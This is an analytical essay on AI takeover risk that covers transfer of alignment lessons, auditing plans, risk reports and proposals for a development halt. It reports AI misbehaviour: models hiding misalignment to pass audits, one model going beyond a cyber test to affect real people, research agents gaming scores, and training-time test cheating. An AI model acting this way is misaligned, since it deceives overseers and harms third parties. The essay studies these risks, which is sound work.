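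He is right that a slide into powerlessness without serious opposition would be surprising. But Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and uprisings, and argue that AI would make them less effective. If so, the timing of resistance matters a lot. A strike might win lasting protections while employers still need the workers, but achieve nothing twenty years later. They think it is still possible to intervene, but leave open where the tipping points are, beyond which human influence would be critically compromised.

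## How much do lessons from weaker AI carry over?

People may one day rely on AIs they can no longer overrule, whether that happens overnight or over decades. How well people fare would then depend heavily on how far lessons from weaker AIs carry over to those AIs. Yudkowsky and his critics have argued about this since 2022, although they often seemed to be arguing about whether people can learn from weaker AIs at all.

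In a 2022 reply to AGI Ruin, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. The first, which Christiano accepts, is that alignment has to work on the first critical try. The second is that people can't learn anything about alignment before that try, which doesn't follow from the first.

Yudkowsky rejects the second claim in his 2026 essay *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He wrote that NASA had learned from its earlier probes before it lost the Mars Observer, but not enough. A commenter on the essay turned this into a general answer to Christiano, arguing that the question is whether people learn enough about alignment beforehand, not whether they learn anything. The commenter saw the same mistake in two other writers, and compared them to someone who, when a painter asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent, replies that the painter is forgetting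 that sales help pay the rent.

Another commenter checked Christiano's charge against AGI Ruin and concluded that it was only mildly exaggerated. Yudkowsky granted there that people can gather information from weaker systems, but in later items he was extremely negative about its value. On this reading, Yudkowsky thinks that weaker AIs can teach people something, but far too little. Comparisons with space probes and wars can't show how much people can learn from weaker AIs, an objection Ryan Greenblatt made in the same discussion. He thought everyone involved accepted that there would be a critical try but disagreed about how much would carry over to it.

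### A risk at each level of capability

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky's defenders had also accused of missing the point, restated his view without the word "try". At each level of AI capability, he wrote, there is some probability of a catastrophe from which people can't recover. They can lower that probability by first studying how to align and control less capable AIs, having those AIs do useful work, including alignment research, and strengthening the world's defences. How much this preparation helps depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how closely those AIs resemble the next ones. The process repeats until there is a catastrophe or people hand over to AIs that can manage the problem from then on.

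This version works whether a single AI or many together could take over, and it makes the dispute easier to express in numbers. If p₁ is the risk from the first dangerous generation of AI, p₂ the risk from the second given that people survived the first, and so on, the chance of surviving n generations is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The table applies this to ten generations. The risks are illustrative.

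| Risk from the first generation | Change with each generation | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Rises by a fifth | 4% |
| 10% | None | 35% |
| 10% | Falls by a tenth | 51% |
| 10% | Halves | 81% |
| 50% | Halves | 29% |

If the risk stays at 10% per generation, the chance of survival falls to about 0.5% after fifty generations. If the risk halves each time, the chance never falls below 81%, however many generations follow, because the later risks add up to so little. The difference matters because, as one commenter pointed out, AIs may keep building successors long after the first superintelligence, mostly without human involvement. Each AI in that chain would have to care about people and build a successor that does too.

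The last row shows that halving the risk can't make up for a very dangerous start. If the first generation carried a 95% risk, people would have at most a 5% chance of surviving, whatever happened afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks people would almost certainly fail the first time if they used methods like today's, so how fast the risk would fall later matters little to him. In his view, the lessons have to come from AIs too weak to be dangerous. Someone who thinks the first dangerous generation would probably behave well can also hope to learn from that generation.

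Researchers disagree about what would reduce the risk. Marks expects preparation to reduce it substantially, and complains that Yudkowsky discusses ways such work could fail without engaging with the best reasons to think it would succeed. Greenblatt puts most of his hope in handing safety research over to AIs that would do it well. He adds that this makes it unclear what counts as the first critical try, which could be the handover as a whole, the first time AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence they eventually build.

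Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, ending once superhuman AIs discover an alignment method that works for all their successors. But he doubts that the first AIs able to deceive their developers could also find one quickly. They would probably find it much easier to make the next generation smarter than to make it reliably aligned.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect practice alone to reduce the risk much. He thinks careful engineers succeed at hard projects because they start with a design that should work according to well-understood science. He argues that NASA in the 1970s, however careful, could not have made a contagious virus that stopped people ageing, because nobody knew what a finished one would look like. In his view, ten generations of AI would improve safety only if people came to understand why their methods worked.

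### Reasons to expect little transfer

Item 13 of AGI Ruin argues that lessons might not carry over because many of superintelligence's alignment problems won't appear in weaker systems. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that deliberately behaves better than it otherwise would in order to deceive its developers, which only a fairly capable AI could do. With no other information, he guessed that deception would come around the middle of the order in which such problems appear, so about half of them would show up only after AIs had begun to deceive people.

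The guess also implies that about half of the problems would show up earlier, so people could learn a good deal from weaker AI. But they could solve that half and still fail, because any one of the remaining problems might be fatal, and an AI that was already deceiving them could hide those problems. Yudkowsky granted that researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. They would need to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still worked in stronger systems.

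Deception also limits what people can learn from good behaviour. If a misaligned AI behaved well until it could win, a thousand good test results would be no evidence that its developers had built an aligned one. Real AIs may not hide their goals so consistently, and more testing would make it easier to catch one that sometimes revealed them. How much the lessons carry over therefore depends partly on whether AIs become good at hiding misaligned goals before or after they can act on them successfully.

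An alignment method can also fail without deception, because of ordinary differences between tests and real use, which researchers call distribution shift. One commenter thought that Yudkowsky expects a single relevant difference to be enough for disaster, while the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris either expects fewer such differences or thinks a method could survive several. Small disagreements about the risk from each difference can become large disagreements about the overall risk. If a new system differs from the last in ten ways, and each independently has a 5% chance of breaking the method, the method survives about 60% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, it survives about 11% of the time.

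Taking smaller steps doesn't necessarily make AI development safer. Another commenter compared gradual development to fearing that a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and so first testing one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful. Surviving the small explosions doesn't make the large one safe. The commenter complained that people often praise gradual progress without explaining how the early steps would make the later ones safer. Small tests could help if physicists measured how the heat from each bomb spread and used a theory to calculate what a larger one would do. AI researchers have plenty of measurements, but they lack a theory for calculating from them how a more powerful system would behave.

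### Catching mistakes and retraining

The argument that lessons carry over well starts from the resemblance between successive models. A commenter drawing on forecasting research argued that almost nothing is truly unique, so people can usually learn something from similar cases. Anyone who says that one future step will be crucially different from all earlier ones should have to give a reason. An AI's new ability to win a conflict with humanity is such a reason, but it doesn't show that everything people have learned by then will stop being true.

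Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* turns this hope into a plan for AIs about as capable as human experts. Developers would train a model with ordinary methods and audit it in several ways, for instance by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. Once a version passed, they would release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

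The essay gives a small example from the training of Claude 3.7, when Anthropic found versions of the model that cheated on programming tasks by passing the tests without doing what the developers wanted. Anthropic partly fixed this by adjusting the training. The plan assumes that later failures will also leave traces and have causes that developers can find, but not that researchers will understand alignment deeply by then. The essay predicts that AI developers' understanding will look more like today's machine learning than like aerospace engineering, so the main disagreement with Yudkowsky is over whether that level of understanding is good enough.

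The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first is that after a reasonably small number of attempts, developers will get a model that shows no warning signs. The second is that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The table shows how the second hypothesis depends on one's prior beliefs about alignment, assuming that every aligned version passes the audits.

| Chance that a new version is aligned | Chance that a misaligned version passes | Chance that the first version to pass is aligned |
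|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

An optimist and a pessimist can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same clean audit. The optimist starts near the top of the table, where almost any decent set of audits is enough. The pessimist thinks today's methods hardly ever produce an aligned model, and so expects most of the versions that pass to be misaligned ones the audits missed.

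The audits' combined reliability depends on how different they are from one another. If six audits each miss half of all misaligned models, fewer than 2% of those models pass all six when the misses are independent, but half pass when every audit has the same blind spot. The essay therefore recommends at least half a dozen largely independent methods.

Audits can also become less reliable with repeated use. Each time developers change the training in response to a warning, they may make the model better aligned, or they may make its misalignment harder to detect. Yudkowsky raised the same concern in AGI Ruin about training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts. The Bumpers essay estimates that developers with an excellent set of audits might repeat the process thousands of times without much damage, but that with only two or three methods, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

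The essay predicts that the plan will start to fail once AIs reason substantially better than people. Existing methods would then be less likely to produce an aligned model, and an AI might find ways around the audits that no human tester had thought of. The hope is that by then, AIs at about human level will be doing much of the safety research. The plan therefore needs lessons to carry over twice. First, lessons from today's models have to hold for human-level ones, which is likely, according to the essay, because the differences should be of degree rather than kind. Then the human-level AIs have to work out how to align AIs much more capable than themselves.

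People may learn a lesson from a weaker AI and still not act on it. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay placed much of their remaining hope in methods for reading an AI's internal workings, because catching a dangerous AI in time would turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Someone replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up. Kokotajlo described something similar in several war games at the AI Futures Project. Mildly superhuman AIs told their company's chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next generation, and the chief executive told them to proceed.

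### What current models show

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that its new ones are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. Its three other arguments concern experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and their test results. The report's stated limitations include the possibilities that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The first would weaken the argument from earlier models, and the second would weaken the argument from test results.

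Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", one step up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a security blogger's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found that the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

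If METR is right, the models' safety so far is the kind that carries over least well to stronger models. A model that is harmless because it is weak stops being harmless as it improves, and its record is weak evidence of whether its successors will have good intentions. METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's unredacted internal report, so it is better evidence of a gap in the company's argument than of a problem with the models. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

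A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produced an early failure of the kind optimists hope to learn from. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did then, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. People could recover from this failure. AISI reported it publicly and no longer leaves internet access on by default, and both organisations investigated why it happened.

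XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models might have had better training, which would be a lesson worth carrying forward. Or they might have been more aware that they were being tested, in which case the tests were becoming less informative just as the models became more capable. Both explanations would lead to much the same test results, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. Researchers would need tests that a model can't distinguish from real use, or a way to tell from a model's internals whether it has noticed the test.

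### Can AI do the alignment research?

If AIs could do most of the alignment research themselves, fewer of the lessons people learned from weaker AI would need to carry over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten problems that existing tests can measure, such as deception, power seeking and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For each problem, five copies of an AI research agent spent up to 48 hours working in parallel to improve a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again. It couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and methods that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities were rejected.

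The best methods improved the models on all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to other models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. That is a direct and encouraging measurement of transfer, although none of the models was remotely capable of taking over. The agents had to work on several tests at once to get this result. When they worked on only one, the gains didn't carry over to others.

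Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The methods were also far from complete solutions. In two full runs on agreeing with false beliefs, the best method closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

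In a further experiment, closer to what AI companies hope to do, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised that model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. A weaker AI can therefore do useful alignment work on a somewhat stronger one, at least where a test can measure the result. But the two models were almost equally capable, and the score covered only the ten known problems. The researchers didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

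They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model and hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. They warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores might interfere with the evaluation.

The experiment worked because the agents had scores to improve. Problems that nobody has discovered yet have no test, and some may appear only after an AI has been working for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Suppose a computer can check 95% of the work in capability research but only 80% in alignment research, and AI does the checkable work ten times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. Capability research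 becomes about 6.9 times as fast and alignment research only 3.6 times as fast. Alignment would fall further behind despite the speedup, unless companies put more of their AI labour into it or slowed their work on capability.

Research that is hard to check is also where a misaligned or mistaken AI doing the research could cause the most harm. Chen and colleagues cite Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that human judgement is flawed on such questions, so an AI's errors could go unnoticed. For example, an AI might produce a persuasive but wrong argument that the next model is safe.

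## Which terms of a halt depend on how takeoff goes?

People who doubt that AI will solve alignment for them may want to halt its development, but they can accept some terms of a halt without accepting them all. The blog post *Comments on MIRI’s The Problem* (2025), for instance, strongly endorses MIRI's advice to build an off switch but partly disagrees with its advice to halt for a long time.

Under the six main terms of MIRI's draft agreement, governments would start the halt as soon as they can agree, cap new training runs below the size of today's largest, restrict research, bring in every country, keep the limits for decades if necessary, and use force as a last resort. The case for all six depends on there being a point after which people could not recover from a failure of alignment. Without such a point, governments could let AI companies make mistakes and regulate them afterwards,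 as they do with most industries. None of the terms depends on an abrupt takeoff, but they depend on different further assumptions.

| Term | What it needs besides a final point | What abruptness or speed would change |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | Doubt about where danger begins, or governments that act slowly | Both make waiting riskier |
| Cap training below today's frontier | Algorithms that keep improving | Jumps call for a lower cap |
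| Restrict research | Algorithms that keep improving | Jumps give less warning |
| Cover every country | Other developers who can catch up | Speed leaves less time to bring them in |
| Last for decades | Poor transfer, so that alignment takes decades | Very little |
| Allow force | Sanctions that fail or work too slowly | Speed leaves less time for sanctions |

### The cap, the holdouts, the length and the use of force

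The agreement would let people go on using models that took more than 10^24 operations to train, but its cap would stop developers from training new ones of that size. The cap is below the frontier because better algorithms would keep making training runs of a given size more capable, and the gap gives governments some room for that improvement. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, models trained at the cap will already be more capable than models of that size are now, and perhaps much more so.

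This argument doesn't require a fast or abrupt takeoff, but how much people lose by accepting the cap depends on whether lessons from weaker AIs hold for dangerous ones. The cap stops developers from building more of the AIs closest to the dangerous ones. People who think the most useful lessons come from those AIs therefore give up more than people who expect the lessons to fail anyway. Both groups could still study the large models that already exist.

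A halt would need to cover every country whether takeoff was fast or slow. An AI that could overpower humanity would threaten everyone wherever it was built, and whether it took six months or ten years to build. Takeoff speed does affect how long member countries would have to win over those that stayed out. Scher and colleagues would offer those countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and turn to sanctions if that failed. These methods often take years, so they suit a slow takeoff better.

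Of all the terms of a halt, its length depends most on transfer, meaning whether what people learn from today's models applies to much stronger ones. If three years of studying today's models would teach people how to align much stronger ones, a three-year halt would be long enough, even if the takeoff afterwards were abrupt. If the work takes thirty years, smooth progress doesn't shorten it. Only a takeoff slow enough to provide those thirty years would make a long halt unnecessary.

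Scher and colleagues give a second reason for a long halt. They think governments would want years to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power, even if alignment turned out to be easy. That supports a halt of years, though not obviously one of decades. They also say leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

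The case for force depends on how much time the other members would have. Suppose a dangerous AI would take 10^27 operations to train with today's algorithms, and a country has hidden 10,000 H100 chips. Those chips, running at full speed, would need just over three years to train it, which is long enough to try diplomacy and sanctions. If algorithms had become 27 times more efficient, the same chips would need about six weeks. The members might then have to choose between attacking and doing nothing, even though the takeoff had been perfectly smooth. Whether an attack would be worth the risk of war also depends on how likely the hidden AI is to be misaligned, which in turn depends on transfer. A government that put the chance of disaster at 1% might reasonably refuse to bomb a nuclear power's data centre.

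### Should governments wait for a trigger?

Continuous progress is a reason to halt later. If each AI is only slightly better than the last, people will be able to study systems closer to the dangerous one than any that exist today. They could agree now on a trigger, such as a certain score on a test of AI research, and halt when an AI reaches it. Until then, they would benefit from every safe system below the trigger. Collier objected that MIRI's chip limit would wreck the world economy. Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that people could keep the AI they already had, but he accepted that they would be poorer than if they had safely built the next generation.

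Stopping later would also give people better AI to help them during the halt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of that gap in a week. A group of AI agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 worth of computing power. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A halt that began a few years ago would have had no such agents.

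There is also a political argument for waiting. If voters would tolerate a halt for only five years, those years would be most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most relevant systems to study. MIRI would reject this argument because it wants a halt with no fixed length, and if a halt can last as long as necessary, starting early leaves no less time for later. The disagreement is partly about whether governments could sustain such a halt, which doesn't depend on how takeoff goes.

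A trigger only works if it comes early enough, and a rough calculation shows how early that is. Suppose we measure AI by the computing power that goes into training it, adjusted for better algorithms. The first system to reach the trigger may overshoot it by as much as one full step, s. AI then grows by a further factor, g, while governments negotiate and enforce the halt. The true danger level may also be lower than people's best guess, by a factor u. The trigger therefore has to be below the best guess by a factor of

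s × g × u

In the table, u is 10 and AI normally grows tenfold a year. The numbers are illustrative.

| Takeoff | Time governments need to act | Largest step (s) | Growth before they act (g) | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 1 year | 3 | 10 | 300 |
| Continuous, at double speed | 1 year | 3 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Abrupt | 1 year | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Continuous | 1 month | 3 | 1.2 | 36 |
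| Continuous, at double speed | 1 month | 3 | 1.5 | 44 |

A continuous takeoff has smaller steps but can still be fast. Suppose the best guess is that AI becomes dangerous at 1,000 times today's level, which it would reach in about 18 months at its normal rate of growth, or nine months at double that rate. If governments need a year to act, development can safely continue for about six months at the normal rate, but at double the rate it should have stopped already. If governments need only a month, development can continue for about 17 months at the normal rate, or eight at double. Preparation can therefore matter more than the speed of takeoff, which is a good argument for building the off switch now, even if nobody uses it yet.

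Employees of the leading AI companies took roughly this position when they signed a letter calling for the ability to control the pace of development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that people must prepare now to have that option. He wrote that until a hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the available tools were poor and it was too early. In a summary of MIRI's book included in Harms's reply, Peter Wildeford wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares also see the ability to pause later as a worthwhile first step, but not a sufficient one.

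MIRI's main objection to waiting concerns u, how far off the best guess could be. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, or how large a training run it would take. Someone who thinks the best guess could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10 would need a margin of about 3,600, even with a well-prepared treaty. With the same best guess as before, we would already have passed the trigger. This argument doesn't assume a fast or abrupt takeoff, but it does require a reason to take the lowest estimates seriously. Without one, it would have justified stopping at any earlier point in the history of computing.

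They also argue that AI research may speed itself up until only months remain, which would increase g.

The final objection is that a halt gets harder to verify the longer governments wait. At today's rate of improvement, the cluster size that inspectors have to look for shrinks by two-thirds each year. After three years, a limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to less than one chip to restrict capability as tightly as before. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could or should monitor those. Inspectors who miss 1% of chips would also leave more unaccounted for as the total grows, from 100,000 out of ten million to 400,000 out of forty million. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but that states may build them once they understand what superintelligence would mean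 for their power.

This last argument is MIRI's strongest reply to people who expect a continuous takeoff, because it holds even if progress in algorithms and chip production is smooth. It doesn't rule out a trigger, but anyone who wants to wait for one would have to start tracking chips now.

People also have to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Harms thinks developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to make most developers change course. Smooth progress could make this worse, since each sign would be only slightly more alarming than the last. A rule written in advance would help, and Anthropic's essay says any credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. But measurements can be ambiguous even with a rule. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's rate of progress had risen by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, a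 range that includes the company's threshold of 2.

### Measures that rest on other premises

The October 2025 statement against superintelligence contains no premise about takeoff. A continuous takeoff would make the ban it proposes easier to apply, because inspectors would see systems just short of superintelligence. But the ban would end only once there was a scientific consensus on safety. That condition assumes that scientists can judge whether superintelligence would be safe before it is built, using evidence from weaker systems or a good theory. If neither could ever settle the question, the ban would be permanent in practice.

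Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill that combines a ban and a pause. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill has not become law.

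The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This is a lower bar than most definitions, which require AI to be far better than people. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Like the first-critical-try argument, it refers to what the AI could do, not how quickly it was built. A regulator could hardly test for this capability directly, because an AI that passed the test would have disempowered humanity.

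The bill lists six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, one trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in a press release that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the bill would outlaw existing systems. That would make it stricter than MIRI's agreement, which lets people keep the models they have. But the bill's pause would end once the regulator was ready, even if nobody had solved alignment. The bill would also bind only the United States at first, although it would commit the government to seeking agreements with other countries.

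Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might win some Republican votes. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported a similar plan by another Democrat, Representative Ro Khanna, whose ban would be temporary. These proposals depend more on how takeoff goes than MIRI's does. If AI research by AI is what would make takeoff fast, then banning it would gain time while giving up much less than a general halt would. If developers could also reach superintelligence by training ever larger models, with people doing the research, the ban would only slow them down.

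A continuous takeoff makes a ban on recursion harder to write. Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. People still chose the research problems and judged the results. Nothing in that rise marks the day when AI began to build AI, so lawmakers would have to pick a point. Companies just below it would be doing nearly the same thing as companies just above it. A limit on computing operations is just as arbitrary, but inspectors can count operations.

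MacAskill would rather slow the intelligence explosion than prevent it. He has put the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 40%, which he describes as high but not extremely high, and he wants people to pursue many measures that each help a little. He supports government monitoring of computing power and thinks that how an intelligence explosion happens matters much more than when. His best guess is that fully automated research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. If governments could spread that progress over four years, it would stay close to its current pace.

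This plan relies on a fast takeoff in a way that MIRI's doesn't, because there has to be an intelligence explosion to slow. It also relies on reasonably good transfer, since people would keep building stronger systems and learning from them. One critic asked MacAskill how a collection of small measures could add up either to decades of delay or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone. The two sides disagree about the plan mainly because they estimate the risk differently. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may not need the measures to achieve either, because halving that risk would be a large achievement, while for someone who puts it at 95%, halving it would still leave a risk of nearly one in two.

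AI companies have made promises that depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic originally promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In an essay in June, it said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, described this as preparation for a coordinated slowdown if models start to build their successors. The company's reason for not pausing first is that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change which one leads.

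If every company making such a promise waits until it can verify that the others have stopped, none will stop until somebody builds the means of verification. Anthropic has said it will help build them but is less confident than MIRI that they will work. It argues that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, whereas MIRI stresses that satellites can find large data centres. Both may be right, because a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go in to find out, and Anthropic notes that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build.

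On 30 November 2026 Anthropic acted alone, on a small scale. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company would use the time to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay in January. He also urged the federal government to provide for pauses in training. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) specified that the pause applied to general release. Delaying release protects the public from misuse of the new model, but it does little to slow an intelligence explosion, because the company can still use the model in its own research. Anthropic seems to recognise this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company suggested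 in its October roadmap that rules on releasing dangerous models may need a companion policy on the speed of research.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on how developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If so, slowing down is useful because it gives developers time to make better choices. Yudkowsky agrees that choices matter in principle, but thinks the only good enough choice now open to developers is not to build superintelligence.

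### Would a halt cause an abrupt takeoff?

A halt could cause the sudden jump in capabilities that its supporters fear, because the first large training run afterwards would use all the chips and algorithmic advances that had accumulated during the halt.

An agreement that only limited training runs to 10^24 operations would allow more capable models as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be 27 times as efficient after three years. A training run at the limit would then match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today.

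The jump at the end of the halt would be larger still. Suppose the computing power available for the largest run also grows fourfold a year, so it is 64 times as great after three years. The next table compares the first unrestricted run after the halt with the largest run before it, counting both chips and algorithms.

| What keeps growing during the halt | Size of the jump after three years |
|---|---|
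| Chips and algorithms | About 1,700 times |
| Chips only | 64 times |
| Algorithms only | 27 times |
| Neither | No jump |

Without a halt, developers would have made the same 1,700-fold jump over those three years, at a rate of twelvefold a year. The halt would have postponed that progress and then released it all at once, leaving no chance to study the systems in between. That would be a serious loss for anyone who hopes to learn from small steps. For them, a badly designed halt could be worse than none, unless researchers had used the three years to make enough progress on alignment.

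The draft agreement would reduce this overhang by banning research into better algorithms as well as restricting training. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, for example from an official list. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules, so a researcher who secretly invented one could not openly use it in a monitored run. If the ban worked perfectly, algorithms would be no better at the end of the halt than at the start. Chips could still pile up, because the agreement would track new chips and monitor their use but would not limit chip production. A sudden end to the halt could therefore cause the 64-fold jump in the table.

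Even without a research ban, algorithms would probably improve more slowly than the usual threefold a year, because developers could no longer run large experiments. A ban would not stop all progress, because some would continue in secret or as a by-product of permitted work. At a tenth of the usual rate, algorithms would be about 1.4 times as efficient after three years and nine times after twenty. At half the usual rate, they would be nearly 60,000 times as efficient after twenty years. The longer the halt is meant to last, the more its safety depends on the research ban, which is probably the hardest part to enforce.

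Developers can also improve AI without larger training runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models such as OpenAI's o-series get better results by using more computing power when they answer a question. They think their proposed agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but that this could change.

An overhang becomes a jump only if the limits disappear all at once. Governments could raise the cap in stages. If each stage allowed a threefold increase and lasted six months, developers would need seven stages, or three and a half years, to use up even the 1,700-fold overhang. People could examine a new generation of AI at every stage. The objection is much stronger against a halt that collapses than against one that governments end deliberately. A collapse is a real possibility, since the agreement leaves existing chips intact and allows members to withdraw with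 a year's notice.

MacAskill raised a related problem. If a halt stops the leading companies first, others have time to catch up, and more companies may be competing when development resumes. Each would then have less room to be careful, even if no chips or algorithms had piled up during the halt. A halt that binds everyone from the start largely avoids this, because the cap would also keep the followers below the frontier. The staged version of MIRI's plan, in which countries join over time, would have to prevent it with export controls.

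In contrast to MIRI, he tentatively leans towards thinking that faster AI development would now be mildly good, though he is close to neutral. An intelligence explosion that started sooner would begin with fewer chips, so a shortage of computing power would limit it earlier and make it take longer, and society would recognise the danger sooner. He would even have liked the world to put a tenth of its economy into AI decades ago and stay at that level, because progress would then depend only on better algorithms. This is a consistent way to avoid an overhang, but it makes sense only for someone who expects the AIs built along the way to be safe enough to learn from.

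## Has the case for a halt changed its premises and kept its conclusion?

MIRI's demands do not depend on a hard takeoff, but Yudkowsky decided that superintelligence would probably be fatal at a time when he expected one. Collier thinks this history counts against him. By her account, he set out his view mostly between 2005 and 2008, when he imagined an AI that programmers would write by hand and that would then rewrite itself. He was sceptical of neural networks for years, which he has since admitted was a mistake. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that is a trained neural network, yet they reach the same conclusion he had already reached about hand-written AI. Collier suspects that they use facts about modern AI when these help their case and otherwise fall back on pure reasoning.

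### What changed and what stayed

The table sets the argument of those years beside the one in the book.

| Premise | 2005–2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How people make the AI | Programmers write it | Developers train it |
| How it gets far beyond humans | By improving itself, probably fast | By any route, fast or slow |
| Why its values go wrong | Nobody can write down the right values, or a procedure that would find them | Training produces goals that fit the training but lead elsewhere in new situations |
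| What it does with wrong values | Gathers resources and resists correction | The same |
| Whether people can recover | No | No |

The claim about resources and resistance, which Yudkowsky calls instrumental convergence, has hardly changed, and it does not depend on how an AI is built. In a debate published by Econlib (2016), he explained it with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could harm people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for paperclips. It would also have reason to improve itself, and to seem friendly until it was nearly certain of winning.

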